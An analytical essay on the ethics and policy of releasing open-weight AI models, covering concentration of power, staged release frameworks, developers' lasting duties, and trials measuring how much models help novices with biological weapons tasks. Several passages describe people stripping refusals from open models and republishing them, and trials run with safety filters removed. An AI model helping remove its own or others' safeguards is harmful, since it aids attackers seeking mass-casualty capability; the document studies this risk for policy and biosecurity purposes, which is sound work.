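Closed models leave a few companies to decide who may use powerful AI, and for what. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute led an early paper on the dangers of open release. She thinks that preventing a mass concentration of power is the clearest argument for open models, according to a summary of her remarks in *Media Monitor* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes open weights as the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, and suggests that such ownership could decide whether people end up as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

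The signatories warn of "single points of failure". If thousands of hospitals and businesses rely on one closed model, they all depend on one company's decisions and share one model's flaws. Kapoor and colleagues compare this with Spectre and Meltdown, security flaws in widely used processors that exposed computers around the world at once. A government can also cut off a closed model. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market over security concerns. No government could have withdrawn published weights that way, which people who fear dependence on a few companies see as the main benefit of open weights but people who fear biological attacks see as the main danger.

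The programmer antirez, who created the Redis database, took the argument further in a reply to Amodei. He believes AI may soon be very dangerous but ranks open weights as the mildest of its risks. He expects the first serious incident to happen inside a leading laboratory, while staff are testing a new model or when someone with access makes a mistake. Developers usually publish open models only after testing them, and after models of similar ability have been on sale for some time. A closed model is a file of a few terabytes that one disloyal employee could leak. He also objects that a handful of chief executives, whom nobody chose for the task, are making decisions for all of humanity.

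The Hugging Face break-in supports his prediction about laboratories, since it began during OpenAI's own testing, but it is weaker evidence about open release. A model can be dangerous both during testing and after publication, and preventing harm at one stage doesn't prevent it at the other. His point about leaks is stronger, because withholding the weights protects nobody if they leak anyway. But a leak may never happen, and a thief may keep the weights to himself, whereas publication certainly makes them available to everyone.

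His remedies are also closer to conditional than to unrestricted release. He wants an international safety organisation with authority over the laboratories, and says that once models are dangerous enough in biology, developers can leave certain branches of science out of open models' training data. He thinks open models are not yet that dangerous. But one of the two disasters he fears most is a few individuals releasing a virus, which also worries people who want to withhold dangerous models.

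If the argument about concentration is sound, the world needs strong open models, and withholding them does political as well as economic harm. But the argument doesn't require developers to publish every model. Open models a few months behind the best closed ones would still give users an alternative, and so would a strong open model with little knowledge of pathogens. The argument is therefore strong against a rule that would keep every leading model closed, but much weaker against one that applied only to models with a proven ability to help build weapons.

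Kapoor and colleagues expect open weights to increase competition among companies that build on AI models, but not among the few that supply chips and computing power. Jensen Huang, chief executive of NVIDIA, the largest of those suppliers, has argued that the freedom to build with AI should not be "limited to a handful of companies", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*. In the same statement, he called for "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards" for both open and closed models.

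Huang's company, NVIDIA, gains from openness, as do many of the other signatories. Forlini points out that open models expand NVIDIA's customer base beyond the big closed developers, some of which are trying to rely less on its chips. NVIDIA also owns Hugging Face. Replit builds its products on other companies' models and saves money when those models get cheaper. OpenAI sells closed models, but Forlini suggests that it may not want the government deciding which models a company can offer.

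Some of the researchers also have industry ties. Peppin worked at the research arm of Cohere, an AI company that later signed the letter, and one of his co-authors worked at Mistral, which also signed it. Employees of Meta and Hugging Face helped write the marginal-risk framework, although its two lead authors were at Princeton and Stanford.

These interests warrant the same caution as Anthropic's income from closed models. Supporters of open weights currently have the advantage in Washington. In late November 2026, a White House official described "strong support" for open weights as long-standing policy, according to The Straits Times (*Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*).

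### If someone else will publish anyway

A developer that thinks its model is dangerous may still see no point in withholding it when a rival is about to publish one just as good. Astral Codex Ten gives the slogan version, "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI", and antirez thinks China's progress will continue whatever the United States does about chips. If the argument is sound, one developer's refusal makes little difference to the danger, though the model could still be dangerous. The argument gives no reason to oppose a rule that binds every developer, although a national law may not reach foreign ones.

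The claim that others will publish anyway can also become true because developers believe it. Suppose ten developers would each prefer that nobody published, but each expects the others to go ahead, so all ten publish. Each can then correctly say that its own restraint would have changed nothing, even though the ten could have prevented publication by all holding back.

One reply is that restraint buys time. A rough estimate of its value is:

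expected deaths prevented = extra deaths a year from open models of this ability × years until someone else publishes an equal one

If open models account for half of the added risk, the survey figures used earlier imply between 600 and 15,000 extra expected deaths a year. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones. A leading developer that kept its model closed for those six months would prevent between 300 and 7,500 expected deaths. If a rival were only six weeks behind, it would prevent about 70 to 1,700. If an equally capable open model were already available, it would prevent close to none.

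The delay does more good if someone uses it, for example to extend synthesis screening to manufacturers that don't yet do it. But it also holds up useful work that needs open weights.

Another reply is that visible restraint by the leading companies might become the accepted standard, whereas no one else will feel obliged to hold back if those companies publish dangerous models. The record is mixed at best. OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages between February and November 2019, partly because it feared large-scale disinformation. It found no evidence of misuse during that time. Kapoor and colleagues credit the episode with drawing attention to the link between release and misuse, but developers have since published hundreds of models on whatever terms they liked, and Anthropic's example did not stop Moonshot. Developers may be more willing to copy an example of testing before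 release, such as OpenAI's with gpt-oss, since they could still publish most of their models.

The last reply is the moral claim that shared causation does not remove responsibility. Suppose two companies publish equally capable models and a terrorist uses one of them to plan an attack. He could have used the other, so neither company's decision made the difference, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither had any part in the attack. We don't excuse an arms dealer for selling to a murderer just because the murderer could have bought from another dealer.

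This reply rebuts the claim that a developer owes nothing because someone else would have published. It is much less help in deciding whether to withhold a model, because a developer can avoid contributing to harm without making anyone safer. It does support giving the same duties to everyone who publishes such a model, including those whose restraint would have changed nothing.

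## The case for conditional release with lasting duties

Under conditional release, the more a model could help someone build a mass-casualty weapon, the fewer people would get it and the longer its release would take. Above some level of ability, the developer would keep the weights private, so for the most dangerous models this position matches the case for withholding. The two positions differ on models that might give an attacker some help but not obviously too much, and on how much responsibility a developer still has after releasing a model.

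### Opening a model in steps

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, set out an early plan of this kind for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. A developer would have to justify each step towards openness with credible evidence that it could keep the risks down. The plan allows for roughly four levels of access:

1. Anyone can download the weights. This may remain right for most models.
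2. Only vetted researchers can download them. This level is for a model that crosses a safety threshold but has clear scientific value. The Centre for Future Generations compares it to UK Biobank, which lets only trusted researchers use its health data and holds them to security standards.
3. Researchers can experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment that never hands over the weights.
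4. Most of the world gets no access. The think tank admits that some future models may be too dangerous for any safe form of openness.

Vetted downloads are less secure than they look, because one researcher can make the weights public for good by posting them online. Suppose each group that holds the weights has a 0.5% chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 10% with 20 groups and about 63% with 200. Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers in early 2023, and somebody leaked the weights within about a week. A sandbox avoids this problem, but researchers then have to trust whoever runs it and can't change the model as freely.

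Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to set the thresholds, with help from specialists in biological and chemical weapons. Otherwise one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They point out that in 2025 Anthropic flagged a possible weapons risk in Claude Opus 4, while the Chinese company DeepSeek openly published an updated model, R1, that did better on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 may well have been harmless, but the two companies were clearly applying different standards.

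In November 2026, Tse, Galeev and colleagues turned the general idea into a procedure in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and at Z.AI, the Chinese company that publishes the GLM models. Their procedure covers only open models near the frontier and sorts them into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can fully publish a green model, provided that even maliciously altered copies would pose an acceptable risk. A yellow model gets a restricted or gradual release. A red model stays unreleased until the developer has reduced and reassessed the risk.

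An open model enters the yellow or red zone at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't refuse or ban users later. Tse and colleagues also let the limit depend on how well society could withstand an attack, so a model that is too dangerous to publish today might become acceptable once more DNA manufacturers screen their orders. This makes sense for a product that a company can withdraw if conditions get worse, but less sense for weights, which stay public even if the defences later weaken and also reach countries that never had those defences.

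Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is an example of a staged release. Citing the risk of misuse, the company first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access through its own servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. So at least one leading Chinese developer will delay publication for safety reasons, whereas critics of restraint often assume that Chinese companies will publish regardless. But Z.AI decided for itself when the model was ready, and it helped write the framework that cites the release as a good example.

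### Testing a model that strangers can alter

Conditional release depends on testing the model first, but the usual safety tests are a poor guide to the risks of an open model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the original model can pass even if many altered copies would fail, and that no one has to check those copies before people use them.

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (RAND, 2026), Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that developers still mostly use testing practices designed for closed models. They proposed four approaches suited to the particular risks of open weights, then reviewed 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family satisfied all four, and most satisfied none. Some developers may have tested more than they disclosed, but outsiders can't rely on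 unreported tests.

Tse and colleagues, who cite the RAND paper, give their own account of what testing an open model should involve:

- Testers attack the model as a misuser would. They train it further for the dangerous task and measure the best performance they can get out of it.
- Outside auditors get the weights themselves, since they can't learn what an altered model would do by sending questions to the original.
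- Testers check whether the safeguards inside the weights survive the many ways in which people modify models.
- They assess the altered model's marginal risk.
- The developer repeats the relevant tests after any important change, for example when it gives the model new tools.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss in much this way before releasing it, so the work is feasible for a large company. But according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers don't yet know how to rigorously estimate the worst that a model could do after people alter it. Testers can show that a model gives dangerous help, but they can't rule it out, because someone with more time or a newer technique might succeed where they failed. That is a good reason to set the limit for publication well below the level of ability that people fear.

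### Which duties outlast publication

Testing is one of eight duties that supporters of conditional release might place on a developer. Publication affects them very differently.

| Duty | Can the developer still perform it once the weights are public? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | No. It can test again later, but only to learn what it has already released | Computing power, specialist staff, delay |
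| Withhold above a threshold | No, except for its next model | Lost users and income, and the lost benefits of openness |
| Build safeguards into the weights | Only in new versions, which nobody has to adopt | Research, and perhaps a model less useful to honest biologists |
| Stage the release | No, once the last stage is over | Vetting users, running servers, delay |
| Warn users and authorities | Yes | Little money, but possible embarrassment and lawsuits |
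| Track altered copies and incidents | Partly. It can see public copies but not private ones | Staff and search tools, for as long as people use the model |
| Help defenders | Yes | As much as the developer is willing or obliged to spend |
| Compensate victims | Yes, if it has the money or the insurance | Potentially more than the company is worth |

Four of these do most of their good only if they happen before full release. Staging is the most exposed to competition. Studying how a new model affects society can take weeks, months or even years, according to a passage quoted in a 2024 report by the US telecommunications agency, NTIA. If a rival is six months behind, the later stages of a two-year staged release may protect nobody.

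Warning others takes comparatively little effort. Suppose outside researchers discover, a year after a model's release, that further training makes it far better at virology than its developer had found. The developer can tell health authorities, DNA manufacturers and the websites that distribute the model. It should probably tell them privately at first, because a public announcement would also inform attackers. Software companies handle security flaws similarly, though they can usually follow the warning with a fix.

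Tracking is harder. Tse and colleagues describe methods for tracing an altered copy to its original model and for hiding identifying marks in the weights, but a determined person can defeat both. A developer can also learn from misuse that closed developers see on their own servers, if they share what they find. None of these methods can detect someone who downloads the weights once and works offline, but tracking can show what the public can easily get, such as a popular copy with the refusals removed.

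Compensation would be possible after a small attack but very difficult after a large one. At the values of a life used earlier, an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Few AI companies could pay that, which is why Gopal and colleagues wanted compulsory insurance. If a model added 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of such an epidemic, the expected loss would be $100 million to $1 billion a year, which is roughly what a fair premium would be. An insurer would also need to know which model the attacker had used, and investigators might never find out. A shared fund, paid for by every developer of sufficiently capable models, could compensate victims without that proof. But a careless developer would pay no more than a careful one unless contributions rose with the danger of each model.

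### Can anyone owe what they cannot do?

The philosophical slogan "ought implies can" means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. A developer can't recall published weights or monitor their use, so its responsibility seems to end on the day it publishes.

This argument is right about control. Moonshot can't recall Kimi K3, so it would be odd to say that it has a duty to. But a developer might owe more than control of later use. A farmer who burns off a dry field on a windy day and loses control of the fire has no duty to put it out, because he can't. He could have waited for calmer weather, though, and he can still call the fire brigade, warn his neighbours and help to rebuild their barns.

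The developer is in much the same position. Before release, it controls the model, so it can owe other people a careful decision about whether to give up that control. If it decides carelessly, it does wrong on the day of release, even if the harm comes years later or never comes. After release, it can still give warnings and help repair any damage. The principle that "ought implies can" doesn't count against any of these duties, because the developer can perform each one when it applies.

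If inability cancelled every duty, a developer could escape responsibility by making itself unable to act, and a decision that was harder to reverse would free it from more responsibility. We don't accept this excuse from a debtor who gives away all his money the day before his loan is due.

The amount of care a developer owes is harder to define. Suppose one developer tests its model thoroughly, with the refusals removed and outside specialists involved, and finds that it gives little help with weapons. Another publishes an equally capable model without testing it. Two years later, somebody invents a cheap training method that makes both models dangerous. Only the developer that skipped the tests was careless, and that is true even if a terrorist uses the tested model. Both developers should warn the authorities as soon as they learn of the new method.

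The careful developer owes no compensation if compensation is a penalty for doing wrong, but may owe it if compensation is part of the cost of a profitable activity that puts other people at risk. The second view is harsh on a volunteer who gives a model away, but reasonable for a company that published its model to win customers. It also makes the outcome depend less on luck, because the careful and the careless developer would both have bought insurance beforehand.

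### When a terrorist makes the final choice

A terrorist who uses an AI model to start an epidemic does so freely and deliberately. Many people think this choice makes the terrorist responsible instead of the developer, even if the developer was careless. For the same reason, people don't blame a hardware shop when a customer stabs someone with a kitchen knife bought there.

The shop is innocent partly because the owner had no reason to expect a stabbing. We would think differently if the customer had asked which knife was best for killing his brother. A developer gets no warning about any particular user, but it knows that some users will remove its safeguards. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper describes a "pretty consistent tendency" for certain users to download new open models, train away their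 refusals and upload the result. He says anyone can find 15,000 such models on Hugging Face with a keyword search. A year earlier, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) put the number at about 7,000. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that the charity Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 collections of files on the site that advertised uncensored models. The counting methods differ, so these figures don't give a reliable rate of growth.

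An attack is much less predictable. Apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using these models. Casper says that people involved in an attack in India had consulted AI models about making poisons such as ricin. A developer should therefore expect stripped copies of its model, and treat their use in a serious attack as a known possibility. The fair standard for what a developer ought to foresee is what it would have known after reasonable tests. If developers were responsible only for foreseeing risks they had actually found, they would have a good reason not to test.

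A known risk may be too remote to matter when the harm is one stabbing, but the same probability matters when the harm is an epidemic. Suppose proper testing costs $5 million (an invented figure), and use the earlier figure of $100 billion to $1 trillion for the loss from an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Testing is then worth its cost if it lowers the chance of such an epidemic by at least 1 in 20,000 at the low end of that range, or 1 in 200,000 at the high end. The world loses far more if the model is withheld than if it is tested, so withholding must reduce the risk by much more to be justified.

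Blaming the developer does not excuse the terrorist. If a laboratory leaves a freezer of smallpox unlocked and a thief uses the virus to kill people, the thief is a murderer and the laboratory was still reckless. They are not equally guilty, and the thief should answer for the deaths while the laboratory answers for leaving the freezer unlocked.

The moral argument needs evidence of uplift, meaning that a model gives attackers much more help than they could easily get elsewhere. Without that evidence, it would spread blame too widely, because chemistry teachers, textbook publishers and search engine companies also know that a few of the people they help may be dangerous. A teacher who explains how reactions work gives a would-be attacker very little that he could not easily get elsewhere, while a model that guided him through each stage of the work and corrected his mistakes would give him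 a great deal. If an open model is no more useful to him than a library, its developer is no more to blame than a librarian. The argument therefore can't establish by itself that any present model is too dangerous to publish.

### Hosts, cloud providers and fine-tuners

Many people besides the developer have a chance to prevent an attack. In a paper that Harvard's Belfer Center published on 15 October 2026, Casper and colleagues examined how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack. They ended it with nine predictions that later events could prove wrong and two invented scenarios. They define a major attack as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Many attacks, including some that involve only computers, would meet that definition with a toll far below that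 of a pandemic.

Casper told the Harvard Gazette that such an attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. This is a fairly safe prediction, because it leaves out only well-guarded closed models. It is also a reason to be as strict with careless closed developers as with open ones. He expects open models to keep trailing by about six months, and thinks that by around Christmas one might match the hacking ability of the strongest closed models of mid-2026. He sees credible risks of a major attack within months or a year or two, "if not now", but is less certain about biological and chemical attacks, where there is less open research.

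Casper also described three ways someone might misuse an open model. They might use it as released, since some open models refuse very little. They might alter it themselves, which Casper thinks would cost at most a few thousand dollars. Or they might download a version whose safeguards someone else had already removed. The developer's choices matter most in the first case, but in the other two, more people could have stopped the misuse.

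Fine-tuners, the people who train a published model further, have the clearest duty of anyone but the attacker. Most do nothing wrong, and many make models more useful, such as by adapting them to a neglected language. But someone who strips the refusals from a model that is highly capable in biology and offers it to the public has removed a protection, and can't blame the developer for that. The European Union accepts a version of this principle by treating anyone who changes a model significantly enough as the provider of a new one. However, many fine-tuners are anonymous, and blame becomes harder to assign each time someone alters the model and uploads it again.

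Websites such as Hugging Face are easier to find. They can delete files, ask users to identify themselves before downloading, and pass warnings on to everyone who has downloaded a copy. Deleting a file doesn't recall existing copies, but it hinders opportunists who wouldn't know where else to look. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that these websites struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules, partly because testing thousands of models properly is expensive. They could at least start with models that advertise their lack of safeguards. Many of those are too weak to help with a weapon, and some have legitimate uses in security research, so banning them all would be crude. A better rule would apply only to models that have had their safeguards removed and exceed a capability threshold.

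Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, may be in the strongest position to prevent misuse for now. Hardly anyone can run a model of Kimi K3's size at home, so most attackers who wanted to use it would need a provider. The provider could check its customers' identities and, if it runs the model for them, filter the answers much as a closed developer does. Homeland Security News Wire's *Guardrails Under Test* recommends legal obligations that cover these companies, as well as pre-release tests of how well a model's refusals resist removal. Obligations on providers will protect less as smaller models improve, because an attacker won't need a provider once a model that runs on his own computer is good enough. They also do nothing about a customer who rents bare computers and hides what he runs on them, or about a provider in a country that ignores the rules.

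In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) criticises the US programme of voluntary safety reviews because it apparently leaves out open models. If so, the government does not review the models that, unlike closed models, nobody can correct after release.

Spreading duties along the chain may lead each party to assume that another is dealing with the problem. Tse and colleagues leave open who should answer for a model that somebody modifies for a harmful purpose. A sensible rule would give each party the duties that only it can perform, or that it can perform most easily. Only the original developer can decide whether to make the weights public, so a host's later safeguards should not excuse a careless decision to release them.

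### Too weak, or too heavy?

Critics who want dangerous models withheld say that conditions won't stop someone planning mass murder, who will ignore a licence. Licences are weak even against governments. Özcan and colleagues mention claims that the Chinese military used Meta's models although Meta's terms prohibited it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that many users will lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, but it is concerned about highly motivated attackers. Copies with the safeguards already removed are easy to find online, so an attacker may not need the skill to remove them.

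Critics are right that duties after release, such as publishing incident reports, don't stop an attacker who already has a capable model. These duties can help the authorities notice a danger sooner and limit the damage, but prevention depends mostly on the decision before release. The case for conditional release therefore depends on how dangerous a model can be before it must be withheld. If developers set that threshold themselves, competition will tempt them to set it too high.

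A weakness of Tse and colleagues' framework is that it bases scrutiny on how a model compares with the best closed models, which keep improving. It calls for the most intensive testing of open models that surpass the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below them. A model that needed thorough tests in January might therefore qualify for lighter measures by December, although it would be just as useful to a terrorist. Tse and colleagues do recognise that small increases in risk add up, and they ask developers to review their thresholds periodically. It would be safer to tie the strictest duties to what a model enables a beginner or a graduate to do, however good the closed models have become.

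Supporters of unrestricted release object that the duties are too heavy. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* acknowledges that testing takes computing power and staff time and can disrupt a company's plans. It describes *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Lahav and colleagues, 2026), which Irregular's chief executive helped write and which starts from the problem of managing risk without holding back innovation. Irregular supports requiring a test only when the burden is proportionate to the risk. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that US rules that penalise open models would favour closed companies at home and give leadership in open models to other countries.

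Much of this objection disappears if the duties apply only to models near a dangerous threshold. A university that publishes a small translation model would then owe almost nothing, and the companies that train the largest models can afford to test them. The point about favouring closed companies is more serious. A lower threshold for open models does treat them more strictly, and compulsory insurance could drive out every open developer except the richest, which would worsen the concentration of power that open release is supposed to prevent. But release without conditions could also hurt supporters of openness. In Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, researchers from the Centre for Future Generations warn that a single misuse "could end openness altogether".

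An exemption for small developers should depend on what the finished model can do, not on the company's size or budget. A handful of people can take a large published model and, for a few thousand dollars, make it much better at a dangerous task. A small team can't easily measure what its model can do, so public testing institutes would have to do this for free or at a price the team could afford.

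## How much current models help with biological weapons

Whether a developer should withhold a model, test it first or publish it depends on how much the model would help someone build a weapon. For biological weapons, researchers have measured this in several ways. The best AI models beat virologists on written tests, and beginners who use them do far better on biology problems at a computer. In the laboratory, though, beginners with AI did only about as well as beginners with the web. Much of the disagreement is about which of these results better indicates how much AI would help in a real attack.

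### Tests of knowledge

The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and failed experiments. Each question comes with a list of statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true statement and no false ones. Even good scores look low under this rule, since a person guessing on a question with five statements would be right about 3% of the time. Experts averaged 22%, with 15 to 30 minutes for each question and access to any resource except AI and help from colleagues.

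*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites the finding that the leading model of early 2025 did better than 94% of the virologists, even within their own specialities. Later models have done even better. Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, scored 57%, according to Anthropic's system card (a safety report on a new model).

A high score does not show that a model could help someone build a weapon. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge of virology, not the ability to misuse it from start to finish. Of the 279 questions, 172 need images, so a model tested on text alone has been tested on only 107. The related Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers organisms that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons, but it too measures only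 knowledge.

How much a model helps also depends on who is asking. Virologists wrote the questions and described each problem in exact technical terms. A beginner whose cells have died may not know which detail is important, and can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one. The comparison with experts also favors the models, because a virologist with a real problem can discuss it with colleagues for a week.

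### Beginners at a computer

To find out what people can do with this knowledge, Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 beginners for eight sets of tasks and compared how they did with AI and with only the web. Those using AI could choose from leading 2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten people from outside science did the written tasks, switching between AI and the web alone from one task to the next. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one long computing task each, with or without AI.

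In the main result, people with AI had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Without AI, people were right about 5% of the time, which is odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, or about 18% accuracy, so accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half, not 4.16. The ends of the interval correspond to accuracies of about 12% and 27%, so accuracy more than doubled even at the low end.

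The gains varied a good deal between tasks:

| Task | Web only | With AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% | 22% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% | 31% |
| A computing task from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | 17% | 78% | No expert scores |
| Long-form virology | 58% | 53% | No expert scores |

Beginners with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, the experts scored 33% and the beginners with AI scored 25%. AI made no clear difference to results on the long-form virology task, perhaps because the researchers had given everyone the published paper describing the method. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

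The models often did better alone than beginners did with their help. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49%, nearly twice the score of people who could choose among several models. Some users may have overruled good answers or not known how to get them. More skilled users could probably have got more from the same models, and AI agents that need less direction might close the gap even for beginners.

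However, the beginners were poor judges of their own answers. When people with AI said they were completely confident, they were right about 45% of the time. In a laboratory, trusting a wrong answer could waste weeks of work, and someone working in secret can't ask an expert to check it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI may be removing a historic barrier to biological weapons, the need for specialised expertise and tacit knowledge. Their results support this for expertise used at a desk. But nobody in the study did laboratory work, and Zhang and colleagues call AI's effect on such work an urgent open question. The written results come from only ten people, so another ten might have produced a noticeably different figure.

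### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the web, and 76 to use the web alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers worked four hours a day in a real laboratory, with no teacher, no instructions for the experiments and no guidance on which materials to use. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

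The tasks simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed, about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

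On smaller measures, the AI group did somewhat better. In that group, 69% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the web group, a gap that would appear about 6% of the time by chance alone. They also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers split the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI helped less with assembling DNA. People with AI asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often suggested the wrong sequences or materials.

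After the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (Comparing 5.2% with 6.6% directly gives a ratio of 0.79 and an interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The upper ends happen to match, but the calculations are different.)

If 10% of beginners could complete a laboratory task with the web alone, this estimate implies that about 14% could complete it with AI (interval 7% to 26%). If the models had made beginners five or ten times as likely to succeed, the results would almost certainly have looked different. Righetti, who helped lead the trial, had assumed an elevenfold rise in his example of a lone attacker, far more than these models seem to have provided.

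The interval is consistent with AI having made no difference, slightly reduced the success rate, or more than doubled it, so reporting the trial as proof of no uplift is misleading. Hong and colleagues didn't find a significant effect, but they could easily have missed a moderate one, and their model gives about an 85% probability that AI helped with a typical task. Even a moderate effect could be serious. If an epidemic would otherwise occur every hundred years, and AI raised the chance of the whole attack by the same factor as the success rate in the trial, an epidemic would occur about every 70 years at the central estimate and every 38 at the top of the range.

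The upper limit also holds only for the people, models and tasks in the trial. The volunteers didn't have to obtain materials from suppliers or set up a laboratory, which would have made their task harder. They had just four hours of training in using AI, and an attacker could have much more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the trial and commented on its design but had no authority over it.

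An earlier and much smaller experiment also provides weak evidence of a modest benefit. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no wet-lab experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. All ten could use the web, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

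On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five who used the web without AI. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without had finished, and chemical analysis confirmed the protein for three with AI and two without. The researchers gave hints to people who were stuck, which may have helped the web group catch up.

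Romero-Severson and colleagues learned more from watching the volunteers. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT with vision and speech kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The researchers conclude that future studies should record in detail where people get stuck instead of pursuing statistical significance. Those records would be useful to someone designing safeguards, but a government deciding whether to restrict a model also needs some idea of how much the model helps.

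### Can laboratory skill be put into words?

One explanation for why models that outscore virologists did so little for beginners in the laboratory is that beginners lack tacit knowledge, such as how to recognize healthy cells or handle them without contaminating them. A model trained mostly on text can't supply knowledge that nobody has written down. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, still lists limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers for non-experts. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed to make effective biological weapons despite having money and trained scientists, which also lends this explanation some support.

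Brent and McKelvey, at RAND, argue that much of this knowledge can be put into words. If they are right, a model trained on enough manuals, papers and online discussions could give a beginner much of the help he would otherwise need from a mentor, at the moment he needs it.

The laboratory trials give some support to both sides. Growing human cells takes clean technique and a trained eye, which biologists traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet 55% of Hong and colleagues' web group taught themselves to do it within eight weeks, far more than the researchers had expected. Beginners can evidently learn some supposedly tacit skills without a teacher. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which suggests that they learned partly by watching. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed.

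The models did badly at assembling DNA because they chose the wrong sequences and materials, which is a failure of explicit knowledge, not tacit knowledge. A better model could correct that without teaching anyone a manual skill, so part of the reason AI helped so little in 2025 may already have disappeared.

On this evidence, tacit knowledge is a serious but not insurmountable obstacle. Most beginners failed, but five people completed the core tasks using only the web. AI's ability to lower the obstacle further may depend on whether it can act as a mentor, for example by watching someone work and correcting mistakes. The talking model at Los Alamos was bad at this, and 40% of the AI group in the larger trial never showed a model a picture, so neither experiment was a good test of what an AI tutor with a camera could do.

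### Trained biologists

Biologists with doctorates already have many of the practical skills that beginners lack, so good information may be more useful to them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* raises the possibility that experts in neighbouring fields, such as a bacteriologist who has never worked with viruses, will use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

RAND and OpenAI reported null results in 2024. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had improved people's performance at planning how to acquire a biological weapon by a factor of 2.53, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*. In that kind of trial, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan, either with the web alone or with a version of Claude whose safeguards Anthropic had removed, and the consultancy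 Deloitte graded the results. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it reviewed, which included DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu (now Z.AI).

To test Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic recruited biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons. In one trial, 28 of them had up to 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a known virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the web, ten had the older Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview without its safeguards. The model also attempted the task five times by itself. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

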